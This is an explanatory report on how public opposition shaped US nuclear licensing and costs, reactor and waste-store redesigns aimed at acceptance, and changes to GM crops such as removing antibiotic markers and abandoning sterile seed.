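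### From objections to design changes

In the 1970s, a US utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) issued both until 1975, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. A licensing board held a hearing on each permit. Residents, environmental groups, towns and small utilities could join as *interveners* and raise issues that the applicant and the AEC's staff had to answer.

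*Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978), a federally funded study at the California Institute of Technology, reports that interventions in reactor licensing became normal from 1969. Montgomery and Quirk knew of no case in which a board had refused a licence because of an intervention, and interveners rarely got a reactor moved to another site. Interveners were much more successful at changing the general rules. For example, small utilities demanded antitrust hearings, and in 1970 Congress made an antitrust review compulsory for every new reactor.

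Environmental objections led to a larger change. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to weigh all of a reactor's environmental effects before licensing it. The AEC then required new environmental impact statements for every plant that was not yet operating, including those under construction. By October 1972, the trade magazine *Electrical World* estimated that construction had been delayed at 48 plants since the ruling began to affect schedules.

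The AEC was tightening its safety rules at the same time and applied new standards to unfinished plants too. In 1971 a study of emergency core cooling, the system that keeps a reactor from overheating if it loses its normal coolant, delayed five plants and led to requirements that added about $4 million to a typical reactor. Rules from 1971 to 1973 on water intakes, noise and similar matters added an estimated $12 million per plant.

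*The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1984), describes how such rules affected construction. Builders had once held pipes in place with simple supports that cost a few hundred dollars, but by the late 1970s they had to fit shock absorbers costing many thousands so the pipes would survive an earthquake. Structural steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality elsewhere, almost entirely because of quality-control procedures. Manual work rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity for a plant started in 1967 to an average of 21.6 hours for plants due in 1982–85.

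Construction also took longer. Reactors with permits from 1966 to 1971 took about 60 to 80 months to reach commercial operation, while those with permits from 1971 to 1974 took 120 months on average. Coal plants took close to 60 months throughout.

A utility borrows money during construction and earns nothing from the plant until the plant runs, so delay adds interest. In one example, the Office of Technology Assessment assumed 7% inflation, a 12% interest rate, and prices for nuclear labour and materials that rise two percentage points faster than inflation. It compared the final cost with the "overnight cost", what the plant would cost if builders could finish it in one night.

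| Time to build | Increase over overnight cost | Increase after removing general inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 123% | 30% |
| 12 years | 233% | 48% |

The four extra years raise the cost by about half before adjusting for inflation, but only by about 14% in real terms (1.48 ÷ 1.30). Delay alone therefore raised real costs less than the headline figures suggested. However, the example assumes a fixed design, and in the 1970s designs often changed during construction. A plant that took longer to build was still unfinished when the next set of rules arrived, and the resulting changes delayed it further.

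Each new rule raised the cost of reactors, and nothing regularly brought it down again. The higher cost also gave opponents another argument. By the late 1970s, as Montgomery and Quirk describe, environmentalists and many neutral observers were saying that reactors were too expensive even if they were safe. The analyst Irvin Bupp concluded that opponents had used licensing to make utilities pay for what opponents saw as the harm reactors did to society.

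After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required emergency plans for the area around each plant, which gave local governments a new way to object. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that the area around the new Shoreham reactor could not be evacuated safely and refused to help plan an evacuation. The owner finished Shoreham but never ran it commercially.

Opposition to nuclear power did not lead to requirements on reactors in every country. According to research cited in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (Benson, 2019), Japan built reactors more cheaply and quickly than the United States partly because its national government routinely bought off local opponents with payments to towns, fishermen and farmers.

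### How much of the cost rise opposition explains

A typical US reactor completed in 1971 cost about $430 per kilowatt, in 1982 dollars and without interest. One completed in 1978 cost $1,020, and reactors due between 1983 and 1987 averaged $1,880, more than four times the 1971 cost.

Montgomery and Quirk think the increases before 1970 came mainly from bottlenecks, because manufacturers, builders and AEC staff could not keep up with a surge in orders. After 1970, they think the main cause was the general rules that interveners had helped to bring about. They reached this conclusion by tracing the industry's history and did not test it statistically, because they considered the sample too small and the plants too different from one another.

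Their own figures suggest that the hearings themselves caused little of the early delay. The average time to obtain a construction permit rose from 10.5 months for applications made in 1966 to 37.7 months for those made in 1970, while the share contested by interveners rose from 6 out of 13 to 9 out of 12. But uncontested applications also slowed, from 8.7 to 28.3 months. If contested and uncontested cases had each taken as long in 1970 as in 1966, the larger share of contested cases would have added at most two months to the average.

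This calculation may understate the interveners' influence. Montgomery and Quirk note that AEC staff spent time preparing for questions interveners might raise, which could have slowed the uncontested cases too. The average for uncontested cases is also unreliable because it covers only three applications from 1970.

Benson tested whether political opposition raised the cost of nuclear plants by comparing US states. If it did, nuclear plants should have cost more in states with stronger environmental politics, and the difference should have been smaller for coal plants, which attracted less opposition at the time. Benson analysed 111 reactors and 116 coal plants, controlling for size, start date, local incomes and other factors. Reactors cost about 20% more for each standard deviation by which a state's policies were more liberal. The estimate for coal plants was about 3%, which was statistically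 indistinguishable from zero.

The data do not clearly show that nuclear and coal plants differed, because the margin of error for coal is wide enough to include 20%. Benson had no direct measure of opposition to each plant, and the number of environmental groups in a state did not predict its costs. A comparison between states also misses the effect of federal rules that applied to all of them. Benson's result therefore supports the idea that politics raised nuclear costs, but it cannot show how much of the national increase politics caused.

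*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) uses the builders' accounts to divide the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and measure how much each contributed to the increase between 1976 and 1987, a period in which the reactor model stayed the same. Indirect costs, such as head-office engineering, site supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the rise. Most of these were "soft" costs, which paid for services rather than parts of the plant.

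Soft costs can still come from regulation. If a new standard forces engineers to redo their calculations and supervisors to document every weld, the expense appears under engineering and supervision. In the federal database that Eash-Gates and colleagues used, explanations for the soft costs include the spread of safety rules, repeated design changes to meet them, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale among workers.

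Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute roughly 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction work. About 40% came from other declines in productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials. The remaining 30% came from research and development, including a redesign for passive cooling. Safety regulation probably accounts for at least the first 30%, because the redesign was also meant to improve safety and the rules may have indirectly caused some of the lost productivity. The estimate covers only direct construction costs, which for the containment building were 3–4% of the whole plant's cost in 1976 and 1987.

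Productivity in nuclear construction fell most sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island. Over the period of the study, it fell five to six times faster than in construction generally. The timing suggests the stricter oversight after the accident played a part. But management mattered too, since reactors due in the 1980s under the same federal rules cost from $840 to $3,540 per kilowatt. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that costs fell by 8 to 10% for each site a utility had already built on. Plants in the Northeast cost 30 to 40% more, mainly because of higher wages and shorter building seasons.

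Regulation therefore explains a substantial part of the rise, but nobody has measured how much of that regulation came from public opposition. Some rules followed events that would have worried engineers even without public opposition, such as a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Opposition was also not the only cause of the industry's decline. Growth in electricity demand slowed from 7.1% a year in 1960–72 to 2.6% in 1973–82, and utilities' finances deteriorated. Cancellations already outnumbered new reactor orders in 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident.

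### Whether requirements loosen when support returns

High public support has not been enough by itself to loosen the rules. Support was as high in 2010 as it is now, yet the NRC kept a central principle of radiation protection that it is only now trying to remove. The current changes began in May 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to license reactors faster and adopt "science-based radiation limits". The administration wants to quadruple nuclear output to meet growing electricity demand, including from AI data centres. Greater public support probably made the order less risky politically, but demand for power explains its timing better.

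The NRC has completed some of the licensing changes. In October 2026 it issued a final rule that lets applicants use test data from reactors built for the Departments of Energy and War, the first major reactor rule finalised under the order, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still show that their own design meets the NRC's requirements. A second final rule that month is meant to settle most contested hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months, Newsroom America reports. Interveners used these hearings in the 1970s.

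In November the NRC announced that its independent panel of safety experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, would concentrate on novel designs and significant safety issues. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as a direct final rule, which skips the usual proposal stage. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) covered a much larger change, a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that was still a proposal at the time.

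In the most disputed proposal, the NRC would stop requiring operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). US law sets maximum doses for workers and the public, and for about 50 years ALARA has required operators to keep doses below those limits where reasonably achievable. The NRC would keep the limits and require stricter protective measures as a worker's dose approaches the maximum. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA. In July the NRC expected to finish its rule within months, and the change was still pending in late August (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*).

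ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, adds a risk of cancer proportional to the dose. If the model is right, every reduction prevents some harm, and the only question is whether it is worth the cost. If doses below some threshold are harmless, reducing them further achieves nothing. The evidence does not settle the matter, because researchers struggle to distinguish cancers caused by low doses of radiation from all the others (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*).

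Pappas warns that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, replies that the agency is removing ambiguity, not lowering the standard. The NRC also argues that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. Both sides could be right about the rule, because the legal maximum would stay the same but operators would have less reason to stay far below it. Whether doses rise would depend on how operators respond.

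Faster hearings may also move opposition elsewhere instead of ending it. Federal law reserves nuclear safety regulation for the national government, but Benson recounts how California banned new reactors in the 1970s by citing the uncertain cost of storing their waste. Gallup found that 53% of Americans oppose a plant in their area, which suggests that state politicians could still win votes by resisting one.

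Looser rules may not reverse the rise in costs either. At the two most recent US reactor projects that Eash-Gates and colleagues studied, Vogtle in Georgia and VC Summer in South Carolina, crews placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than expected under industry guidelines. Nieh expects few changes at existing large reactors and sees the main benefit for companies designing new, smaller ones. But those companies cannot count on the new rules lasting. A reactor that takes as long to license and build as recent ones have would still be unfinished when the next president takes office in January 2029, and a new administration could try to restore the old requirements before the reactor opens.

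## Reactors and waste stores redesigned to win acceptance

Most rules that followed public opposition added equipment and checks to existing reactor designs. After Three Mile Island, some engineers suggested starting over with a reactor so simple that people could see why it was safe.

### Weinberg's case for a new reactor

Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, led the best-known study of this idea, *The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984). His group judged that existing reactors already posed very little risk to the public. Changes since the accident had cut the estimated chance of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats, to between a third and a sixth of its earlier level. Every commercial type of reactor met the NRC's proposed limit of one melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The group thought this rate acceptable for a world with 500 reactors,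 although at exactly that rate there would be a melt about every 20 years. It expected most accidents to release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had predicted.

Engineers could also make conventional reactors safer by adding to them. For Sizewell B in England, the designers included four emergency diesel generators instead of two, more pumps, and a second containment shell. They estimated that a core melt would be about a hundred times less likely than at a typical US reactor. The additions raised the capital cost by about 20%.

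Weinberg and colleagues still recommended developing a different kind of reactor, partly because conventional ones have compact cores that heat up quickly when cooling fails, leaving little time to respond. In a large reactor that lost its cooling, the water would warm by about 30°C a minute even after the chain reaction had stopped. Safety therefore depends on pumps, valves and operators responding correctly within minutes, and critics can question each of them. The hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s lasted 23 months and filled 22,000 pages.

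The group's other main reason was public acceptance. It argued that no regulator can satisfy everyone when half the public regards a technology as dangerous. A reactor whose safety came from simple, built-in features "could profoundly increase the acceptability of nuclear energy". But the group admitted it could not say how much reactors would have to improve before attitudes changed. It also hoped such a reactor would withstand sabotage, suit countries with less experienced operators and reduce the risk to investors.

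Two of the study's advisers put the argument about acceptance more strongly. David Freeman, a director of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, predicted that people would not be reassured to hear that a reactor would fail once every 100,000 years instead of once every 10,000. They had little faith in the risk analysis behind such numbers, because it had failed to predict Three Mile Island. H.G. MacPherson, a consultant to the study, thought no rational person needed to worry about existing reactors. But he said that most people have to rely on experts, who disagree in public, so those reactors might remain unacceptable "no matter how safe I say they are".

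### How PIUS floods its own core

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the products of splitting uranium are radioactive. Conventional reactors need pumps to carry this *decay heat* away. In 1979 the Swedish company ASEA-ATOM set out to design a water-cooled reactor that would not need them, which it called PIUS, for Process Inherent Ultimate Safety. The company's article *Adapting the LWR to future needs* lists being easy for a layman to understand as one of the reactor's design criteria.

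In PIUS, the core sits at the bottom of a column of hot water about 30 metres tall, inside a huge concrete vessel of cold water. The cold water contains boron, which stops a chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Openings without valves connect the hot column to the cold pool at the top and bottom. Reisch (2007), in *Unusual Concepts of Nuclear Power Reactors*, describes how bundles of tubes in these openings, called density locks, keep the hot and cold water in stable layers so that they do not mix.

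Cold water is denser than hot water, so the pool pushes inwards with a pressure of about half an atmosphere. During normal operation, the circulation pumps run at exactly the speed that balances this push. If the pumps stop, pool water flows into the core from below. The boron ends the chain reaction, and the water carries off the decay heat as it warms, rises and circulates back through the pool. None of this requires an instrument to detect the failure or an operator to respond. The pool holds enough water to keep the core covered for about a week, after which fire engines could top it up.

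The design was harder to engineer than its principle suggested. Weinberg and colleagues found that a surprising number of factors affected the boundary between hot and cold water, which made the computer model complicated and its validity uncertain. Reisch reports that an electrically heated test rig verified the basic design. Crews would also have had to maintain the equipment through deep water, and nobody knew what the concrete vessel would cost in the United States.

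### How the gas-cooled reactor's fuel survives

The modular gas-cooled reactor relies on fuel that can survive without active cooling. German and US companies each designed a version in the 1980s, and China later built one based on the German concept. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, describes the Chinese fuel. It is made of particles about a millimetre across, each with a core of uranium dioxide inside layers of carbon and silicon carbide, which trap radioactive material. Between 10,000 and 20,000 particles go into a ball 60 millimetres wide, and helium gas carries the heat away from thousands of these balls.

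If the helium stops flowing, the core warms up, which slows the chain reaction. Decay heat continues, but it is spread thinly because the 1980s designs produced only about 3 kilowatts per litre of core, compared with 100 in a conventional pressurised-water reactor. The heat can therefore escape through the graphite and the vessel wall before the fuel particles become hot enough to fail. However, a large vessel produces relatively little electricity.

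Leaks into the core are a danger, as well as loss of cooling. Air can react with the hot graphite, and water can do the same while also speeding up the chain reaction. GRS therefore describes the Chinese plant as a reactor with inherently safe characteristics, not as an inherently safe reactor. MacPherson made a similar distinction in 1984 and considered PIUS the only design that deserved the stronger description.

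### Why neither design sold

Nobody built PIUS or the two modular gas-cooled designs of the 1980s. US utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, and the American Nuclear Society's *Inherent and engineered safety* also cites a licensing backlog that made quick approval of a radically new design very unlikely. Weinberg and colleagues estimated that a 100-megawatt PIUS prototype would cost about $500 million and take 10 to 12 years. Until somebody paid for a prototype, no utility could know what a full-size plant would cost or how reliably it would run.

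Gas-cooled reactors had a longer but discouraging record. According to Gougar's *HTR History*, Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 because technical difficulties had undermined it commercially. Germany's THTR-300 closed the same year, after the equivalent of 423 days at full power. Gougar attributes that closure to politics and money, while GRS lists technical, safety and economic reasons. The US regulator stopped reviewing the American modular design in 1996.

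The National Academies' *Nuclear Energy* points out that the challenge with the modular gas-cooled reactor was to make a safe design economical, the reverse of the usual problem. The reactor's low power density and small size raised the cost of electricity. Its designers had left out a conventional containment building because the fuel particles were supposed to hold in the radioactivity, and the cost would have risen further if regulators had insisted on one.

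A later US gas-cooled project ran into similar difficulties. Kadak (2016) mentions little interest from utilities, cheap natural gas and a licensing process that was hard for reactors not cooled by water. Even an acceptable reactor has to compete on cost with gas and coal, and in the United States the new designs failed to find buyers before the public had much chance to accept or reject them.

### Passive cooling in later reactors

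The idea survived in more conventional plants. *Passive safety* uses natural forces such as gravity and convection to perform a safety function. Westinghouse applied it to a pressurised-water reactor, the AP600, which stores large volumes of water above the core. In an emergency, a few valves open and the water drains down without large pumps. The NRC certified the design in 1999, but US utilities found it too small, so Westinghouse enlarged it into the AP1000. Two AP1000s now operate at Vogtle. The Summer project also received its licences, but it was later cancelled, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023).

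China's modular gas-cooled plant, the HTR-PM, began commercial operation in December 2023 after about eleven years of construction. Earlier that year, its builders tested each of its two reactors by cutting power to the helium blowers and water pumps. Both reactors cooled down without active intervention. *Testing the feasibility of multi-module HTR NPP* (Dong, 2025) presents this as the first confirmation that inherently safe reactors can exist on a commercial scale, and connects it to Weinberg's programme.

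The tests are strong evidence about one kind of accident, but they did not reproduce a leak or a failure to shut down, because the helium stayed inside the reactor at a controlled pressure and the shutdown system operated. GRS considers that simple calculations show passive cooling would also be enough after a leak. NEA's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) joint project extended to 2027* describes three full-scale loss-of-cooling experiments on a gas-cooled reactor, which provide further measurements.

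Small modular reactors, which companies hope to build in series from standard parts, also use passive safety. In September 2026, after a 14-month review, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permitted the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) to build a BWRX-300, a 300-megawatt reactor in which water circulates by natural convection. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that TVA has set no construction date and is still negotiating over who will pay. The first BWRX-300 is under construction in Canada.

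In November the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas, which it counts as its third for an advanced reactor in 2026 (NRC, 2026). The reactors use the same type of coated fuel particle as the HTR-PM. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), Dow has not decided whether to build them and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. It would need a separate licence to operate them.

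The Xe-100's developer expects its fuel to justify an emergency planning zone of only 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for conventional reactors. If the zone is a circle, its area shrinks by a factor of 1,600, so most or all of it could fall on the owner's land. A county could not easily block such a plant by refusing to plan an evacuation, as Suffolk County did at Shoreham. The smaller zone may therefore reduce how much local acceptance a reactor needs, whether or not it improves people's opinion of the reactor.

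### Safety, cost and acceptance as separate aims

Most of these designs had several purposes, but some purposes mattered more than others.

| Design | Measured or estimated safety | Cost | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | Main aim: core melts about 100 times rarer than at a typical US plant | About 20% more | High population density nearby led to stricter requirements |
| PIUS | No known route to a core melt, but no plant to test | Fewer safety systems, but an expensive vessel | An explicit aim, including that a layman should understand it |
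| Modular gas-cooled reactor | Tests confirm passive cooling after a loss of power | Low output for its size | Part of Weinberg's case for it |
| AP600 and AP1000 | Less reliance on powered equipment | A main aim of the AP600: simpler and cheaper than large plants | A hoped-for result of better safety |
| BWRX-300 | Natural circulation and passive safety systems | A main aim: one standard design for many sites | TVA says its compact size suits the landscape |

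The most informative comparison is between PIUS and Sizewell B. According to their designers, both would have made a core melt much less likely. Sizewell B relied on more equipment, which only a specialist could assess, while PIUS was designed so that the reason for its safety would be obvious. Being obviously safe doesn't count in a standard risk calculation, so a designer who cared only about expected deaths would not have spent money on it.

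### Sealing nuclear waste underground

Even a reactor that could never melt would leave radioactive waste. Weinberg and colleagues listed waste, safety and cost as the public's most common concerns. The usual plan is *geological disposal*, which means burying the waste several hundred metres down in stable rock, behind several barriers that slow any escape. Spent fuel takes roughly 100,000 years to become no more toxic than the uranium ore it came from.

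No government or company has lasted anywhere near that long. Engineers therefore preferred at first to fill a store, seal it and leave it, so that its safety would not depend on people guarding it. The same reasoning underlies passive reactor design, though over a much shorter period. This approach still allows time before burial, and Weinberg and colleagues recommended keeping spent fuel at reactor sites for 50 to 100 years first, partly so that it would not overheat the rock around the store.

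Thorbjörn Fälldin, who had campaigned against nuclear power, became prime minister of Sweden in 1976. The next year parliament passed the Stipulation Act, which barred the owner of a new reactor from loading fuel until it had shown how and where the waste could be stored with absolute safety. The plan could cover either the spent fuel itself or the waste left after reprocessing, which separates out the reusable uranium and plutonium.

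The utilities had reactors close to completion, so they needed a convincing design quickly. Their joint project, KBS, published a plan for reprocessed waste by the end of 1977 and one for spent fuel in 1978. The second plan put the fuel in copper canisters with walls 20 centimetres thick. Copper suited the legal test because it corrodes extremely slowly in groundwater that contains no oxygen. A long-lasting canister gives protection even if surveyors have missed cracks in the rock.

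The law did not define what counted as proof. Fälldin's coalition collapsed in October 1978 over nuclear policy, including whether the first plan met the law's requirements, and the next government accepted the plan in 1979. Parliament replaced the law in 1984, but the copper canister remained in use in later designs. In the current design, KBS-3, each canister has a copper shell 5 centimetres thick around an iron insert and sits about 500 metres down in crystalline rock, surrounded by clay that swells when wet.

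Critics continued to question the copper, which some researchers argued could corrode even in water without oxygen. In 2018 a Swedish court advised against approval until the waste company, SKB, had resolved doubts about the canister. The radiation safety regulator supported the project, and the government approved it in January 2022. SKB received its environmental permit in October 2024 and began surface work at Forsmark, north of Stockholm, in January 2025. It plans to bury the first canisters in the 2030s and finish around 2080.

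### Keeping disposal reversible in France

France also chose deep disposal, but opposition led it to postpone sealing the store. In the late 1980s, residents and farmers protested against test drilling at several possible sites, and Prime Minister Michel Rocard suspended the work in 1990. A 1991 law restarted the research and required scientists to study both reversible and irreversible disposal. In 2006 parliament required the store to remain reversible for at least 100 years and kept for itself the decision to close it.

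*Retrievability* means that operators can take the waste packages back out. *Reversibility*, as a 2016 French law defines it, includes retrievability but also requires that later generations be able to continue the project or to reconsider and change earlier decisions. It addresses a technical objection and also the moral objection that sealing a store binds later generations to a decision they had no say in.

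France's planned waste store, Cigéo, would lie about 500 metres down in clay near the eastern village of Bure. Its designers plan to line the narrow tunnels for the most radioactive waste with steel, so that machines can pull the packages out again. Operators would have to ventilate, maintain and monitor the access tunnels for more than a century, which would cost money and expose more workers to the ordinary dangers of working underground.

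Longer access can also weaken isolation. Air from open tunnels corrodes steel and dries the nearby clay, which can then crack. If a war or an economic collapse ended maintenance before closure, the open shafts would give water and people a way in. But monitoring might reveal a faulty package while operators could still reach it. Whether longer access is safer overall depends on whether a design mistake is more likely than a later failure of the institutions maintaining the site.

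Waste can remain retrievable after the tunnels are filled. Sweden plans to pack clay around each canister and fill each tunnel soon after use, so the store would not depend on continuous maintenance. Recovery would be slow and expensive but possible. SKB has freed a full-size canister from swollen clay at its underground laboratory at Äspö.

Cigéo is several years behind the Swedish project. Andra, the French waste agency, applied for a construction licence in January 2023. Under its 2025 timetable, a technical review and a public inquiry would come before a government decision in late 2027 at the earliest.

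### Whether the redesigns changed opinion

Weinberg's programme assumed that people would accept a reactor more readily if its safety were obvious. National polls provide little evidence for this. By the end of 2011 the NRC had approved both the AP600 and the AP1000, which use passive cooling in an emergency, yet opposition in Gallup's polls peaked about five years later. Support has since recovered, but few supporters give safety as their main reason. But the polls are a weak test, because most respondents had probably never heard of passive cooling.

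Bisconti's 2026 survey found wide acceptance of small reactors, but this is weak evidence too, because the question placed the new reactor beside an existing plant, and the site may have mattered more to respondents than the reactor's size.

The experiment by Abdulla and colleagues suggests a limit to what redesign can achieve, because a redesigned reactor is still called "nuclear". But if people respond mainly to the severity of a possible accident, as Sjöberg found, they should prefer PIUS to Sizewell B, since PIUS was meant to eliminate core melts rather than make them rarer. A direct test would give all participants the same accident figures but explain passive cooling to only half of the participants.

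A rough comparison of the Swedish and French waste stores does not suggest that reversibility increases acceptance. Swedish law does not require the country's store to be reversible, yet the council of Östhammar, the municipality that includes Forsmark, voted 38 to 7 in 2020 to accept it, and SKB's own surveys have found that about four in five residents support it. In France, parliament guaranteed reversibility in 2006, but opponents disrupted public meetings about Cigéo in 2013, and protests continued afterwards.

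Other differences between the two places probably matter more. Östhammar could veto the project and already had a nuclear power plant that provided jobs, while Bure had neither. French opposition might also have been stronger without the guarantee. Still, the comparison shows that a community can accept a store without a legal right to reverse it, and that such a right is not enough to end opposition.

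## Genetically modified crops: changing the genes and the method to meet objections

Breeders of GM crops have also changed their designs in response to opposition, and they faced more specific complaints than reactor designers did. Opponents objected to particular genes and to the species those genes came from, both of which breeders could change.

A *transgenic* crop carries a gene from a species it could not breed with. To make one, scientists copy the gene, often from a bacterium, and attach a stretch of DNA that switches it on inside a plant. They then fire it into plant cells on tiny metal particles or insert it using *Agrobacterium*, a soil microbe that naturally inserts DNA into plants. Only a few cells take up the gene, so scientists traditionally added a second gene, a *marker*, that protects cells from an antibiotic, and then used the antibiotic to kill the cells without it. They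 grow the surviving cells into plants, choose one in which the new gene works well, and cross it with commercial varieties for several generations.

### European opinion since 1996

Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, measured support for GM food five times between 1996 and 2010. The figures below, from the European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010), are the percentages of people with an opinion who wanted GM food encouraged.

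| | 1996 | 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66 | 58 | 61 | 53 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 59 | 53 | 52 | 27 | 30 |
| United Kingdom | 52 | 37 | 46 | 35 | 44 |
| Greece | 49 | 21 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| Germany | 47 | 42 | 40 | 22 | 22 |
| Austria | 22 | 26 | 33 | 24 | 23 |

According to the report's chart, 23% of EU residents were in favour in 2010 and 61% were against, with people without an opinion included in the total. The report's text gives 27% and 57%, but these appear to be the 2005 figures.

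The usual explanation for the fall begins with BSE, or mad cow disease. In March 1996, after years of saying that British beef was safe, the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The first large shipments of GM soy arrived from the United States that autumn, mixed with ordinary beans, so food companies could not easily offer customers a choice. In 1998 the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. The Royal Society, Britain's science academy, found the study flawed, but during 1999 the main British supermarkets moved to take GM ingredients out of their own-brand food. Several EU governments also blocked new approvals from 1999, and none were granted until 2004.

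British shoppers had at first been willing to buy GM food. In early 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée for less than the ordinary kind. Customers bought about 1.8 million cans before the shops withdrew it in 1999. They knew what they were buying and what they gained from it, which was not true of the soy.

BSE explains at most part of the decline. The 1996 survey, taken about six months after the British announcement, still found majority support in several countries. Support in Germany and the Netherlands fell most between 2002 and 2005, long after the crisis. The United Kingdom, which had by far the most cases of BSE, was the most favourable of the 32 countries in the 2010 survey. BSE may have made people more likely to distrust regulators when GM food arrived, but later events must also have mattered.

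Safety reviews gave little reason for support to fall. In 2010 a European Commission review of 130 research projects over 25 years concluded that GM crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies found in 2016 that GM foods on the market were as safe to eat as others, although heavy use of herbicide-tolerant crops had left farmers with resistant weeds. Yet doubts about safety were the best predictor of opposition in the 2010 survey, ahead of a perceived lack of benefits. Gaskell's *Agricultural Biotech And Public Attitudes In The EU* found that Europeans who opposed GM food were still very positive about using genetic engineering to make medicines.

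More recent Eurobarometers measure concern instead of support. The EU's food safety agency, EFSA, commissioned 26,374 interviews in March and April 2025, according to its *2025 Eurobarometer on Food Safety in the EU* (2025). People who had heard of at least one of 15 food topics could choose up to five that worried them most. EFSA's *Special Eurobarometer 103.3 Food safety* (2025) shows that 25% chose GM ingredients and 9% chose new biotechnology such as genome editing. When interviewers asked about food risks without offering a list, only 6% of people mentioned GM organisms or biotechnology.

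*Europeans Now Less Skeptic About GMOs* (2020), published by ISAAA, which promotes crop biotechnology, reports that concern about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019. However, people in 2005 rated each hazard separately, while those in 2019 had to pick a few from a list, which would have lowered the figure even if nobody had changed their mind. GM food is probably less prominent among Europeans' worries than it was, but these surveys cannot show whether more people now support it.

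### Removing antibiotic-resistance genes

A marker gene has no further use once scientists have found the altered cells, but it remains in every cell of the crop. Opponents feared that bacteria in the soil or in an animal's gut could pick up the gene, making infections harder to treat. In 1996 the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy was seeking EU approval for a maize with a gene for resistance to ampicillin, a common antibiotic. Britain's advisers on novel foods opposed using the maize as unprocessed animal feed for this reason.

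Most specialists thought antibiotic-resistance markers posed little danger, because genes very rarely pass from plants to bacteria and many bacteria already resist the antibiotics in question. In 2009 the European Food Safety Authority judged that two widely used markers were unlikely to cause harm, although two of its scientists disagreed. A 2001 EU law had already required regulators to phase out resistance markers that might harm health or the environment, by the end of 2004 for crops on the market.

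Breeders found several ways to avoid antibiotic markers. They can use a different marker, such as a gene that lets cells live on a sugar most plant cells cannot digest. They can also insert the marker separately from the useful gene, then keep only the offspring that inherit the useful gene without the marker. This takes an extra generation and means discarding many plants. It does not suit apples and potatoes, which growers propagate as clones, because crossing would break up the variety's combination of genes. For these crops, breeders can put short recognition sequences on both sides of the marker and use an enzyme to cut out everything between them.

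These methods met the objection, but support did not visibly increase. Between 2002 and 2005, when the phase-out was taking effect, support for GM food fell in 13 of the 15 countries with figures for both years. It might have fallen further if the markers had stayed, but few shoppers can have known they were there.

Regulators and campaigners did know about marker genes, so keeping one in a crop could cause problems for its developer. BASF's Amflora, a potato grown for industrial starch, contained a marker gene that became a main point of dispute. The EU approved Amflora in 2010 after more than a decade of review, and BASF stopped selling GM crops in Europe two years later.

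### Giving up sterile seed

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton-seed company, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. The method uses three added genes. The first makes a toxin that kills the embryo in a ripening seed, but a piece of DNA in front of this gene blocks it from working. The second makes an enzyme that can cut out that piece of DNA, and the third makes a protein that keeps the enzyme gene switched off.

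Before selling the seed, the company would soak it in a chemical that disables this protein. The enzyme then removes the block. The farmer's crop still grows normally, because the toxin gene becomes active only late in the development of the next seeds. Those seeds look ordinary but will not sprout.

Farmers would therefore have had to buy new seed every year. A campaign group called the method "Terminator" and warned that it would hurt poor farmers who save part of their harvest to plant. Monsanto, which was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land, became the main target. In October 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in a letter to the president of the Rockefeller Foundation that Monsanto would not commercialise sterile-seed technology.

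In making this promise, Monsanto gave up a way to protect its patents and a possible safety feature because of an objection that was mostly about farmers' independence. GM seed that falls during harvest or transport can grow the following year and spread the added genes. Sterile seed could have reduced this risk but probably not eliminated it, since the chemical might not work on every seed. Pollen could also have carried the toxin gene into a neighbour's crop and killed some of the seed there. The US National Research Council concluded in 2004 that no single method of biological confinement was likely to be completely effective.

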